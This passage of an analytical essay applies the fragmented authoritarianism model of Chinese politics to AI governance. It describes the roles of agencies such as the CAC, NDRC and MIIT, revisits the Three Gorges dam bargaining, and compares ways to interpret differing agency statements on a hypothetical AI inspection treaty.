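# Fragmented Authoritarianism and the Analysis of Chinese AI Governance

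## How China's party and government make AI policy

Fragmented authoritarianism is a model of Chinese politics in which several agencies share authority below the top leadership, and policy often moves only when they agree. Political scientists developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s, largely from interviews with economic officials. The model is relevant to artificial intelligence because at least eight central agencies are involved in Chinese AI policy, and their officials do not all talk about it in the same way. Outsiders therefore have to judge what they can conclude when two agencies speak differently about AI rules.

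Two press conferences in November 2026 show why it is not obvious how China's party and government make AI policy. At the first, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). At the second, three weeks later, an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation talked about standards. China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

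The two statements are weak evidence of a split between planners who want a statute and standard-setters who prefer softer tools. The market regulator runs China's standards system, so its official would have talked about standards whether or not the agencies disagreed. Harder cases require some knowledge of who answers to whom in Beijing and what each agency is responsible for.

### Who answers to whom

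China has two parallel hierarchies, one belonging to the Communist Party and one to the state. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, heads the state administration and brings together the premier, the vice-premiers, the state councillors and the heads of the ministries. Real power lies with the Party. Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that it reaches the ministries either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside the state bodies. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote this guide in 2026, after Washington and Beijing had agreed to start government talks on AI. He warns that outsiders find the rivalries among these bodies very hard to understand, and he calls parts of his account informed speculation.

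The legislature is the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee acts for it between yearly sessions. At a single meeting on 6 November 2026, the Standing Committee adopted several laws, ratified an agreement to found an international AI organisation and removed the minister of industry and information technology, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Despite these broad formal powers, the congress usually acts as a rubber stamp for the Party and the State Council, according to a note in the translation of the *plan for the reform and functional readjustment of central state agencies* (2018) by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Any arguments over a law therefore tend to come earlier. In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan expected the State Council and the congress to be the gatekeepers of any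 national AI law, with most of the drafting and wrangling going on among the ministries beneath them.

Relations among those ministries depend on bureaucratic rank. Every Chinese agency has a formal grade, and a unit cannot give binding orders to another of equal grade. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists the NDRC and the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, industry and information technology, public security, state security and commerce in one group, the departments that make up the State Council. If the science ministry wants something from the industry ministry, it has to persuade that ministry or find a superior who will instruct both. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, traced the need for agreement to this ranking system and the division of functions among agencies, which together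 mean that on many matters no single body has authority over the others.

Agencies of equal rank can differ in influence. In his chart, Sheehan places the NDRC and the internet regulator slightly above their peers because both have gained power over AI. The NDRC also has a large say over funding, which gives other agencies a reason to listen to it even where it cannot give them orders.

A Party commission is one way to settle disputes that ministries of equal rank cannot settle among themselves. It is a Communist Party body that directs several agencies in one policy area, and the top leaders who chair it outrank any minister. (The NDRC, despite its name, is a government ministry, not a Party commission.) Many Party commissions began as less formal committees called "leading groups". The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Appendix A* describes these groups as bringing together the main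 stakeholders on a priority topic and helping them reach a consensus.

Commissions meet only occasionally, so an existing agency usually serves as their permanent office, which gives it close access to top leaders. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the clearest example. According to NPC Observer's chart, it is both an office under the State Council and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi Jinping used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. The CAC can therefore issue rules as a state regulator while answering to a Party body.

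AI falls within the remit of at least four commissions, which cover cyberspace, science and technology, finance and the economy, and foreign affairs. Two agencies that disagree over AI may therefore have different patrons. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, for example, runs the office of the economic commission and once headed the NDRC, which his protégé now heads. Sheehan describes several such links between the NDRC and senior leaders but admits that he does not know how much influence they amount to, which shows how little an outsider can infer about influence from an organisation chart.

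### What each agency does

The CAC is the main author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. It has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and it requires companies to register certain models and test them before release. For most of the time it has regulated AI, its chief concern was political content, but in the past two years or so the CAC and the bodies under it have also addressed psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

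The NDRC became involved in AI through computing infrastructure. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy across ministries, and it now also leads "AI+", the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy. The evidence for the coordinating role is limited, although analysts often repeat the claim. The leadership never announced the role, and Sheehan has heard, but could not confirm, that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group of ministries.

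The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was probably the lead author of China's 2017 national AI plan, and it led the plan's implementation. Since the 2023 reorganisation it has housed the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, and its influence now comes mainly from advising leaders on where the science is going and funding large projects. It is less involved in domestic regulation than it used to be. For instance, MOST led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive fields of research, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took the lead on the final regulation requiring them in 2025.

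The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and supplies much of the technical work behind them, often through bodies it supervises. One of these is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that also tests and certifies products.

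The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) leads China's AI diplomacy. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates the ministry's AI work, and the head of the department also holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs.

Three more ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Public Security handles the law-enforcement side of AI regulation. The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Commerce deals with export controls.

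Sheehan's 2023 essay describes how a typical rule moves through this system. The CAC first brings an issue to the attention of the Party's Central Committee. Once the Central Committee approves the issue for regulation, the CAC writes a draft, often with help from experts at institutes attached to MIIT or MOST. When the text is final, the CAC brings in other ministries as co-signatories, which secures their support and adds their enforcement powers to its own. As far as Sheehan could tell, Xi's role was to set the direction. In a 2018 speech, Xi called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, and he left the details to others. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in fields where he is personally involved, but they did not describe him as directing the AI rules.

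The rule on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, grew broader as it developed. It began with the Party's anger in 2017 at news apps that used software instead of editors to choose what readers saw. The CAC's final version also covered the scheduling of delivery workers, whose working conditions had caused a public outcry, and excessive price discrimination, which the authorities added during their 2021 crackdown on large technology platforms. A single Chinese rule may therefore address several concerns, even if some of them had no agency pushing for them.

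### Which texts bind anyone

Chinese bodies publish a great deal about AI, but much of it is not binding. The most authoritative domestic text would be a law passed by the legislature, and China still has no single national law on AI. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, and Sheehan thought at the time that one might appear that year or the next. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) recounts how the government then put the project off while it concentrated on catching up with American models. The NDRC official's promise of November 2026 concerns this law.

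The State Council issues plans, which rank below laws. Its 2017 plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Such plans instruct ministries and local governments but do not by themselves place legal duties on companies. Officials take them seriously, and provinces and cities responded to the 2017 plan with their own strategies, research parks and subsidies.

Nearly all of China's binding AI regulation has taken the form of departmental rules, which ministries and agencies of similar standing issue within their own fields. Under the recommendation-algorithm rule, companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion must file a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with information on how they train and use the algorithms. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app. Binding rules may still contain unenforceable clauses.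 Singer and Sheehan cite the duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

Chinese law divides technical standards into mandatory and recommended ones. Companies may in principle ignore recommended standards, but doing so would often be unwise. For example, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, wrote detailed security requirements to accompany the rules on generative AI, and developers came to rely on them as the clearest way to comply. In 2025, TC260 and the national cybersecurity coordination centre CNCERT also published a framework that lists AI risks up to and including loss of human control. The framework is not binding, but standards bodies now use it to guide what they write next, so some of its contents may later reach companies in a more binding form.

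Diplomatic initiatives are even further from imposing legal duties. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China released in October 2023, is a statement of principles that does not legally bind any government, including China's. It is still an official position, unlike a report from CAICT or an article by a Tsinghua University professor. Experts at such places have shaped Chinese rules, sometimes down to the wording, but their publications do not bind or instruct anyone. A disagreement between two experts, or between an expert and a ministry, does not by itself show that two ministries disagree.

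### What counts as a binding international rule

Binding international rules are obligations that a state accepts by treaty or similar agreement, with or without inspection. For example, a treaty could set up an international agency whose inspectors could enter an AI developer's offices or a large computing site to check that nobody there was training a model above an agreed size. A member state that turned the inspectors away would be in breach. A treaty could also require its members to report serious AI accidents to one another but provide no way to check that they did. That requirement would also be binding, though much less demanding.

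The inspection agency is the more useful example because it would cut across so many Chinese jurisdictions. The MFA would presumably negotiate it. Inspectors would visit companies that the CAC regulates and MIIT promotes, as well as computing sites that matter to the NDRC's plans, and the Ministry of State Security would almost certainly care about foreigners examining either. Each agency would have its own reasons to care about the terms, but that is poor evidence that any of them has taken a position on the question or fought over it.

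A treaty about AI need not limit what developers may build or provide for inspections. In July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China when 29 countries agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The Standing Committee ratified the agreement in November. It legally requires members to pay annual contributions and to give at least a year's notice before leaving. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists the organisation's functions, which include building members' capacity to use AI, coordinating their strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development, but not inspection. He thinks the organisation could one day produce binding norms on AI, but the founding agreement puts no limit on what a Chinese developer may build and gives no outsider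 the right to inspect. A Chinese official's praise for the treaty therefore does not show whether that official, or any other agency, would accept inspections.

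## What the fragmented authoritarianism model claims

The standard version of the model comes from *Policy Making in China*, a 1988 book by the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. More than half of the book is about energy, including about 100 pages on petroleum and 70 on the Three Gorges dam. In 1992 Lieberthal restated the model in his introduction to the Lieberthal and Lampton volume, whose contributors examined how well it applied to other parts of the Chinese state.

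### Why officials have to bargain

Officials have to bargain partly because of the ranking system and the division of functions among ministries. A minister and a provincial governor hold the same rank, so a ministry that wants to flood a valley needs either the province's agreement or a superior willing to overrule the province. The economic reforms of the late 1970s and 1980s added to the fragmentation by letting local governments and agencies raise money outside the central budget. Officials with their own funds could pursue their own projects and pay less attention to Beijing.

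Lieberthal also pointed to changes in procedure. Leaders became less likely to purge or demote people whose proposals had lost, so officials argued harder for what they wanted. Leaders also began to insist on serious feasibility studies, and agencies responded by collecting data that favoured their own plans. Many agencies had to earn more of their own income, which gave them another reason to defend their territory. Ideology also became much weaker as a means of control.

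Lieberthal used "bargaining" narrowly, for negotiation over resources among units that can in effect veto one another. According to Lampton's chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton, this is most likely when two or more agencies have roughly equal resources, none can do the job without the others, and none can force the others to cooperate or persuade a superior to do so. The condition about superiors is demanding because China has many of them. Lampton gave several reasons why a leader might stay out: he may know too little to decide, may not care, may lack the means to enforce a decision, or may disagree with his fellow leaders. Where none of these reasons applies, a leader can settle the matter and the agencies lose their vetoes.

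The usual result is a slow search for consensus, in which officials make deals to win the support of the necessary agencies. Leaders often approve a project "in principle" and leave the awkward details for later, and agencies that dislike the outcome try to reopen it. When officials cannot agree, they pass the dispute to the next level up. Payette and Mascotto (2011), in *"Crafting" China's Energy Policy*, call this a "kick-up" and note that it is risky, because a premier who receives too many unresolved disputes may dismiss the officials responsible. This gives officials some reason to settle.

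Chinese leaders have also tried merging agencies that quarrelled. They combined the water and electric power ministries in 1982 so that, as one official told Lampton, discussions would take place "in the family". Staff kept calling the merged ministry by the two old names, and in 1988 the leadership split it in two again.

### The Three Gorges dam

The Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze River is a classic case of this kind of bargaining. Chinese politicians had talked about a dam there since 1919, and by the 1980s much of the argument was about how high the water behind it should be. A higher reservoir would generate more electricity, hold back larger floods and deepen the shipping channel, but it would also submerge more towns and farmland.

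The merged water and power ministry was the dam's main promoter. In May 1983 the State Planning Commission, a forerunner of today's NDRC, met to review a study by the ministry and the Yangtze planning office that assumed a water level of 150 metres. Yao Yilin, who headed the commission, said the debate had lasted more than twenty years because a high dam would flood too much land and cost more than the state could afford, but the ministries and localities that wanted its benefits would not accept a low one. The State Council approved the low version in principle in 1984.

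Chongqing, a large industrial city upstream, objected. Guo (2012), in *Things you may not know about the history of the Three Gorges*, writes that the city government complained to the Party's Central Committee that, with the water level at 150 metres, the deep water would end well short of the city and 10,000-tonne ships still could not reach it. The city asked for 175 metres. Guo's dates conflict, but by his account the State Council told the planning and science commissions in response to study the water level again. Chongqing had no formal veto over the State Council, but it got the State Council to reconsider a decision it had already made.

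In *China* (1986), a memo on the dam's prospects that drew on research by Lieberthal and Oksenberg, the CIA presumed that the provinces downstream wanted a higher dam for flood control. Most officials outside the ministry who were willing to consider the project preferred a lower dam, which would cost less and displace fewer people. The CIA also suspected that the coal and oil ministries opposed the dam because it threatened their share of state investment.

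The CIA believed that the ministry responded by avoiding a commitment to any dam height, so that supporters of high and low dams would both back the project, and that it hoped to win approval before it had to choose. The ministry also helped plan a new province around the reservoir and hinted in the press that its own people should eventually govern the province. Lampton saw a dilemma in this sort of coalition-building. To gain enough allies, the promoters had to offer benefits to many groups, but that required a bigger dam, which created more opponents.

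In 1986 critics in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, openly attacked the Three Gorges Dam project. The leadership dropped the planned province and ordered another evaluation. Chinese press reports listed the members of two new oversight bodies, and neither included anyone from the water and power ministry. The CIA concluded that the leadership had sidelined the ministry, and doubted that the dam would ever be built. Guo's account is almost the opposite. In it, the leadership took the evaluation away from the planning and science commissions and gave it to the ministry, whose minister, Qian Zhengying, had fought the head of the science commission for it. *The Comeback of the Three Gorges Dam (1989-1993)* (Shi and Ji 1994) also places the group that ran the technical studies under the ministry. The press reports may have been accurate, but the membership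 lists were a poor guide to who controlled the work.

The ministry's evaluation conference approved a water level of 175 metres in April 1987. Builders would construct the dam in a single phase, but the water would rise in stages, with relocation continuing as it rose. Chongqing therefore got its shipping channel and the ministry got a large dam. Phasing the relocation eased the immediate burden but did little for the people who had to move. According to Guo, the evaluation put their number at 1.13 million, and by 2006 more than 1.2 million had gone through Chongqing's resettlement programme.

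Lampton's other case, the Danjiangkou dam on the Han River, involved a more explicit trade. In 1965 planners wanted a dam of 152 metres, but the provinces of Hubei and Henan wanted a higher one for power and irrigation. The centre agreed in 1966 to 162 metres, with the water held at first to the level planned for the lower dam. Because Hubei stood to gain more than Henan, it agreed to take 80,000 of the people the reservoir would displace in Henan. Henan was poorer and weaker, but it could hold out for better terms because each year of delay left Hubei with floods and power shortages.

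The Three Gorges case ended less like a negotiation. In early 1989 Yao, by then a vice-premier, said that work could not begin within five years, and 272 delegates to the National People's Congress petitioned for postponement until the next century. After the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests that June, the authorities banned a prominent book by the dam's critics. Shi and Ji write that opponents received a third of the speaking time at a State Council meeting in 1990. The decisive meeting was an enlarged session of the Politburo Standing Committee in February 1992. Several leaders raised doubts about silt, resettlement and one-sided publicity, and Premier Li Peng told the project's backers that income from an existing dam belonged to the state, not to their ministry. General Secretary Jiang Zemin then urged everyone to end the debate. In April the congress approved the dam by 1,767 votes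 to 177, with 664 abstentions.

Critics of the dam describe this as plain authoritarian rule. Probe International (1994), a Canadian environmental group, wrote that supporters packed the key bodies while the authorities silenced opponents. A human rights report, *The Three Gorges Dam in China*, emphasises Li Peng's determination to force the project through. Guo and Shi and Ji were also critics, and the losing side may exaggerate how far the winners rigged the process. Even so, the model fits the long dispute over the dam's height much better than the final decision, which top leaders made after the state had restricted the opposition.

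The delay is also weaker evidence of bargaining than it first appears, because a united leadership that was short of money and worried about war might have waited just as long. According to Guo, Mao held the project back in the 1960s because he feared war with the Soviet Union, and in 1986 the CIA thought China would struggle to find the foreign loans. The details of the dispute are better evidence, such as Chongqing's demand for 175 metres and the plan that granted it.

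### The views it was meant to correct

Much earlier writing on China treated its leadership as a unitary rational actor. In this view, top leaders identify a problem and choose a response shaped by their values or their struggles with one another, and the rest of the system largely carries it out. A rival school described China as "cellular", a country of largely self-contained localities whose officials could block information going up and weaken orders coming down.

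Lieberthal thought both views had merit but neglected the agencies in between. He argued that bureaucrats affect what leaders know, which options reach them and what happens to their decisions afterwards. A rational-actor scholar would explain the dam by asking what Mao, Deng Xiaoping or Li Peng wanted, while someone who saw China as cellular would look at what the counties along the river could obstruct. Neither would have much reason to ask why a water ministry avoided naming a height for it, or why the ministry's reports on costs and benefits differed from those of other agencies.

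Lieberthal acknowledged that the model resembles the analysis in Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, a study of how organisational routines and bargaining among officials affect national security decisions. Like Allison, he accepted that leaders reason about problems, but not that their reasoning explains everything. But Allison wrote about national security, while the China scholars mostly studied investment projects and followed them down to the provinces. A treaty on AI inspections would be closer to Allison's subject than to theirs.

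Lieberthal also did not regard China as a pluralist system. He described it as somewhat but not totally fragmented, with parts that lacked any legitimate autonomy from the leadership. Nobody seriously questioned the right of the top leaders to make decisions or redistribute power as they saw fit. But the leaders had difficulty getting good information and willing cooperation, and officials were most likely to ignore them when instructions were vague or the leaders seemed divided.

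### Where the founders had no evidence

Lieberthal sorted China's main national organisations into six clusters: the economic agencies, propaganda and education, personnel, civilian coercion (the police, courts and intelligence services), the military, and the Party's territorial committees. Nearly all the research behind the model came from the economic cluster. Beijing wanted foreign trade and investment in the 1980s, so its economic officials were unusually willing to meet foreigners. Some scholars could systematically interview officials up to the rank of vice-minister, but none had regular access to serving ministers or anyone above them.

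Foreign affairs was not among the six clusters. Lieberthal recognised it as important but limited his list to organisations with nationwide hierarchies and strong executive power. This matters for AI because the agencies involved come from very different parts of the state. The NDRC and MIIT are economic agencies, the sort that the model's founders knew best. The Ministry of State Security belongs to the civilian coercive cluster, where no foreign scholar had enough access to offer major insights. The MFA is in none of the clusters. An analyst who assumes that the MFA and the NDRC would bargain over an AI treaty as the water ministry and Chongqing did over a dam goes well beyond the original evidence.

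The 1992 volume found much less bargaining elsewhere. Lynn Paine described education policy as a process of "groping", in which the centre set loose standards and poorly funded units found ways to cope. Melanie Manion found that middle-level bureaucrats carried out a policy on the retirement of officials when their instructions were clear and tended to ignore it when they were not. Jonathan Pollack found no sign that reform had made bargaining more important in the military. Carol Lee Hamrin emphasised personal relationships among leaders near the top, and Nina Halpern described competitive persuasion among research institutes, which tried to convince leaders but had no veto.

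Lieberthal concluded from these studies that bargaining is more likely when tangible resources are at stake, when each side needs the other, and when the rules for making the decision are unclear. Policy also has to leave officials some leeway in how they carry it out. A dispute over which province should host a subsidised computing centre could easily meet these conditions. An inspection clause in an AI treaty meets them less clearly. It would affect who controls access to companies and data, but it would not give the ministries money to divide, and the leadership might allow them very little discretion.

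Lieberthal qualified the negative findings. Researchers may have missed some bargaining over propaganda or education because it is harder to see than bargaining over budgets. He also admitted that the volume contained little about the Communist Party itself, because outsiders knew so little about how it worked. That gap is awkward for any account of AI policy in which Party commissions settle disputes among ministries.

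### Bargaining without fragmentation

Andrew Walder raised a more basic objection in the same volume. He studied how city governments and the enterprises under them negotiated over taxes, profits and subsidies. There was plenty of bargaining even though budgetary power in the cities was concentrated. Walder traced this bargaining to the enterprises' operating conditions. The state still fixed many prices, some firms had inherited much better equipment than others, and the rules were unclear. A factory manager could therefore argue that a standard tax bill was unfair to his factory, and city officials would often adjust it. Both sides wanted to limit their risks and distribute money in a way that seemed fair.

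If Walder was right, bargaining is not good evidence of fragmented authority. A powerful regulator may bargain because its rules do not fit every case. Suppose an AI company persuaded the CAC to relax a testing requirement for one product. This would suggest the requirement was negotiable, but it would not show that the CAC shared control over it with another agency. Lieberthal accepted this point and wrote that the extent of fragmentation alone does not determine whether people bargain at the lower levels of the system.

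### Who else can take part

Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, kept the original account of how policy works but argued that more people had learned to take part. He focused on "policy entrepreneurs", who spend time, money or reputation promoting a policy in the hope of a later return. In China these included officials with a marginal role in an issue, journalists and members of non-governmental organisations. Gaps between agencies gave them opportunities to influence policy, and they adopted tactics that bureaucrats had long used against one another.

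Their success depended heavily on how they framed an issue. In one dispute, officials presented a hydropower project near the ancient Dujiangyan irrigation works as part of western China's economic development. Opponents recast it as a threat to the country's cultural heritage, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau, and through it the Ministry of Culture, a legitimate reason to intervene. Mertha compared three hydropower cases and argued that differences in framing explained why some campaigns did better than others. He then applied the idea to talks between China and the European Union over safety rules for cigarette lighters, a rare extension of the model to an international negotiation.

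If Mertha is right, it is harder to predict from an organisation chart who will influence a policy, because an agency with no formal role may gain one if someone redefines what the policy is about. But the activists and reporters he studied had to avoid seeming to threaten the Party, and he was writing three years before Xi Jinping became Party leader. Some scholars now question whether the model still fits at all.

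### A test on high-speed railways

Researchers can test part of the model with data on high-speed rail. Central government investment in railways rose from 51.6 billion yuan in 2004 to 709.1 billion in 2010, and local officials competed hard for lines and stations. Ma (2017), in *Guardians and Gridlocks*, quotes a newspaper report about the new Party secretary of Shaoyang, a city in Hunan province, who went to Beijing in 2016 to seek projects and funding. He visited nine central bodies in less than four days, including the planning, finance and industry ministries and the national railway company.

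Lieberthal treated fragmentation largely as a product of the ranking system and the reforms. Ma argues that it can also help a dictator share power. Other members of the elite have reason to doubt a ruler's promise to share the state's resources with them, since nobody can punish him for breaking it. The promise becomes more credible if several specialised agencies must each approve a project. A ruler can easily force one agency to give way once, but forcing many agencies to do so repeatedly is much harder. Local leaders then compete for the agencies' support, and those in stronger positions should win more of it.

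To test this, Ma compared how cities fared in the railway programme. In an interview with Phenomenal World (2022), he called local leaders with high bargaining power "cardinals" and those without it "clerics". A cardinal holds posts at two levels of government, as when a city Party secretary also sits on the province's top Party committee. In a review of *Localized Bargaining*, the book that followed the dissertation, Wilson (2023) reports that places with privileged positions in the hierarchy obtained stations most quickly, while some weaker ones resorted to mobilising the public.

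The finding supports the claim that rank affects what officials can get from the central government. It is less direct evidence that agencies in Beijing vetoed one another. Cities whose leaders hold a second post also tend to be larger and richer, and an apolitical railway planner might well connect those cities first. The strength of the result therefore depends on how well the statistics separate the effect of a leader's position from the effect of the city's importance. Railways are also expensive infrastructure, the field in which the model's founders had already observed most of the bargaining they described.

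Ma expected the amount of fragmentation to vary with the policy. Building a railway requires approval from more specialised agencies than appointing an official or transferring money to a province, so the ruler should find it harder to dictate the outcome. The same reasoning would apply within AI policy, where an analyst would need to know whether a measure could go ahead without a ministry's approval before treating that ministry's objection as a veto.

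## How bargaining differs from division of labour, persuasion and command

Two agencies can sound different even when neither objects to anything. Suppose several governments propose an international AI inspectorate. The foreign ministry (MFA) welcomes the proposal. Over the next few months, the industry ministry (MIIT) publishes plans and speeches about developing the AI industry without mentioning inspections.

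In this invented case, the MFA and MIIT may be bargaining over the inspectorate, but they may also be doing different jobs, competing to persuade a leader, or carrying out orders. MIIT may also have received an instruction too vague to act on. Each of these explanations would produce the same two statements, so an outsider has to work out what other evidence each would produce.

### Five explanations

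**Bargaining** would mean that MIIT had something the MFA needed, such as the technical knowledge to write inspection procedures, and that the top leaders were staying out of the matter. MIIT would then be staying silent to withhold its agreement until it got better terms.

Lampton's chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton suggests that exaggerated estimates can be a sign of bargaining. His "iron law of bargaining" holds that an agency or locality will almost always exaggerate what it would lose from another's proposal and understate what it would gain. At the Danjiangkou dam, central officials counted 356,000 displaced people, while local officials, who apparently received money for each one, counted 390,000. Similarly, an institute under MIIT might publish a suspiciously high estimate of what inspections would cost Chinese companies. A concession to MIIT in the final terms would be better evidence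 of bargaining, because an agency that was only trying to persuade a leader would have the same reason to inflate its figures.

**Division of labour** means that agencies say different things because they have different tasks. In the 1980s a research centre under the State Council supervised a thirteen-volume study called "China to the Year 2000". The group in charge gave the volume on science to the science commission, the one on the international situation to an institute of world economics and politics, and the one on transport to the economic commission and the railways ministry. These assignments alone would explain most of the differences in priorities between the volumes. Participants at a symposium in 1983 complained that this arrangement led each unit to neglect the effects of its proposals on other fields. Agencies with separate tasks may therefore have conflicting aims that they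 have not yet noticed or argued about.

The Chinese government still publishes some of its assignments. The State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), a list of planned legislation, names the drafters of 17 bills. For example, the education ministry was responsible for drafting the bill on preschools, and the public security ministry for the one on minor public-order offences.

If MIIT's task is to promote industry, it would have published much the same plans and speeches even if nobody had proposed an inspectorate. An analyst can check this by reading what MIIT published in the year before the proposal. However, MIIT also acts as the China Atomic Energy Authority in dealings with foreigners, according to NPC Observer's chart, and the 2023 list assigned the atomic energy bill to MIIT and the defence science agency. Nuclear energy has a long history of international inspections,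 so MIIT's silence is a little more surprising than a purely industrial ministry's would be. That experience might also make MIIT a candidate to handle AI inspections inside China, which would give it a reason to like the idea.

In the same volume, Halpern called the efforts of research centres to win over leaders **competitive persuasion**. The State Council had set up these centres between 1980 and 1982, mainly on Premier Zhao Ziyang's initiative. Their staff told Halpern that they simply advised Zhao, who could take or leave the advice. They knew that ministries were advising him too. Some ministries responded by enlarging their own research staffs.

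The MFA was one of the competitors, and one of its officials told Halpern that leaders sometimes accepted the ministry's suggestions and sometimes overruled them. A researcher at the rival Center for International Studies thought the MFA usually got its way, and a former member of the center said it later lost influence to the ministry. In the inspectorate case, the MFA might argue that joining early would let China shape the rules, and MIIT might argue that inspectors would learn too much about Chinese computing. A leader would choose between them, and the losing ministry would have no claim to compensation.

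Halpern also found bargaining alongside this process. The centres needed ministries to cooperate with their studies, and offered money, services and the attention of top leaders in return. Their meetings also gave ministries a place to make deals with one another. So the MFA and MIIT could be trying to persuade the leaders above them while bargaining with each other.

**Command** means that leaders decide and agencies carry out the decision. In November 1984 Deng Xiaoping told the Military Commission that the armed forces would be cut by one million people, and the following year's plans reduced the number of military regions from eleven to seven. According to Jonathan Pollack's chapter, units reportedly tried to get round the cuts by squandering funds, stealing equipment and making questionable job reassignments. The reorganisation went ahead anyway, so such resistance does not by itself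 show that a decision is still open to negotiation. Pollack left open whether Deng had won the agreement of senior officers or imposed the cuts on them.

If command explained the response to the proposed inspectorate, the leaders would already have decided to welcome the proposal and told the MFA to say so. MIIT would be silent because nobody had asked it to speak or somebody had told it not to.

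**Vague instructions** produce a different kind of inaction, as in Manion's study of retirement policy. Between June 1978 and the end of 1981, top Party and government bodies issued more than twenty documents on retiring elderly officials, but the personnel offices retired very few. Top leaders agreed on the principle but not on its urgency. The same offices also had orders to restore officials whom the Party had purged in the Cultural Revolution, which was hard to combine with retiring them. The rules set no compulsory retirement age. Workers who met the standards "should" retire under one regulation, while officials "could" retire under the matching one.

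In February 1982 the Central Committee explicitly backed the retirement policy. New rules made age the main criterion for retirement, and pensions improved for most of the veterans. By the end of 1985 more than half of the surviving veterans had retired. The personnel offices had not been holding out for better terms, although they did have to negotiate with the people they were retiring. Manion asked retired officials in one small north-eastern city about these negotiations, and more than half of those who answered had asked for a job for a son or daughter.

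MIIT might be in the position of those personnel offices. If the leaders had told every ministry to support international cooperation on AI safety and also to speed up AI development, MIIT could reasonably speed up development while waiting for details on cooperation. A clear order with a deadline would help distinguish this from bargaining. If MIIT then complied at once and got nothing in return, the vagueness of the earlier instructions would better explain its delay.

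### What an outsider should see

| Explanation | Drafts | Timing | Who signs | After leaders intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Exceptions for particular agencies; loose wording on disputed points | Long delays; settled points reopen | Agencies whose consent the measure needs | Agencies seek concessions in the details |
| Division of labour | Each text keeps to its agency's field | Each agency follows its own schedule | Agencies with relevant duties | Little changes unless leaders reassign tasks |
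| Competitive persuasion | Rival proposals, then a text close to one of them | Many reports before the decision, few after | Agencies the leader chooses | The loser drops its case without compensation |
| Command | Shared wording that follows a leader's text | Agencies move soon after the leader does | Agencies with orders to act | All of them change course together |
| Vague instructions | Principles without deadlines or duties | Many announcements, little action | Often many agencies, since signing costs little | Action begins once the orders are clear |

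These are tendencies, and each column has its own problems. Drafts, for example, can hide bargaining or wrongly suggest it. Yang and colleagues compared 133 bills with the laws that China adopted between 2008 and 2023. Bills changed more when the Party or the public paid attention to them, and less when authority over the subject was fragmented. A draft that hardly changes may therefore be a compromise that nobody dares to alter. Competition among agencies made the drafting of the food safety law ambiguous, which fits the first row of the table, but leaders also produce ambiguous drafts when they have not made up their minds.

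A late law is only weak evidence of disagreement, because delay is common. The political scientist Rory Truex found that 48% of Chinese laws miss the period set for them in legislative plans and that about 12% take more than ten years, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Authoritarian gridlock* (2018). He connects these outcomes to divisions within the ruling coalition and to sudden bursts of public attention.

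Later changes to a policy are ambiguous too. Xue and Zhao (2018), in *Truncated Decision Making and Deliberative Implementation*, describe how the Chinese government cuts decision-making short to respond quickly to a serious problem, and leaves much of the deliberation until the policy is in operation. An amendment six months after a rule takes effect may therefore mean that an agency has reopened an argument it had lost, or that officials are doing the thinking they had no time for earlier.

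Signatures are hard to interpret because procedure requires many of them. The State Council's (2013) work rules require either a State Council act or joint rules from the departments concerned when a matter falls within the remit of two or more departments, so a joint signature may show only that their duties overlap. Before sending a request up to the State Council, the lead department must consult the others. If they still disagree, it lists each side's reasons, proposes a solution, has the heads of the other departments countersign, and submits the file. A countersignature can therefore accompany a written record of disagreement. That record would be excellent evidence, but outsiders rarely see it.

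The same rules limit what anyone can learn from public statements. Members of the State Council, including the ministers, may object to a decision internally, but they may not say or do anything that contradicts it until the State Council makes a new one. They also need the State Council's consent before giving a speech or publishing an article on a major question it has not yet decided. The State Council has since amended the rules, adding clauses on following the Party's instructions and removing provisions on transparency, according to the South China Morning Post's *New work rules for China’s State Council put the party firmly in charge*.

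If the foreign minister himself welcomed the inspectorate proposal, he had probably cleared the statement with someone above him, so it would be risky to treat it as his ministry's own preference. If MIIT had argued against the proposal and lost, the public record might look the same as if MIIT had never cared.

### Who owns the issue, and what the policy should be

Agencies can fight over who leads on an issue, drafts the rules and gets the staff. They can also fight over what the policy should be.

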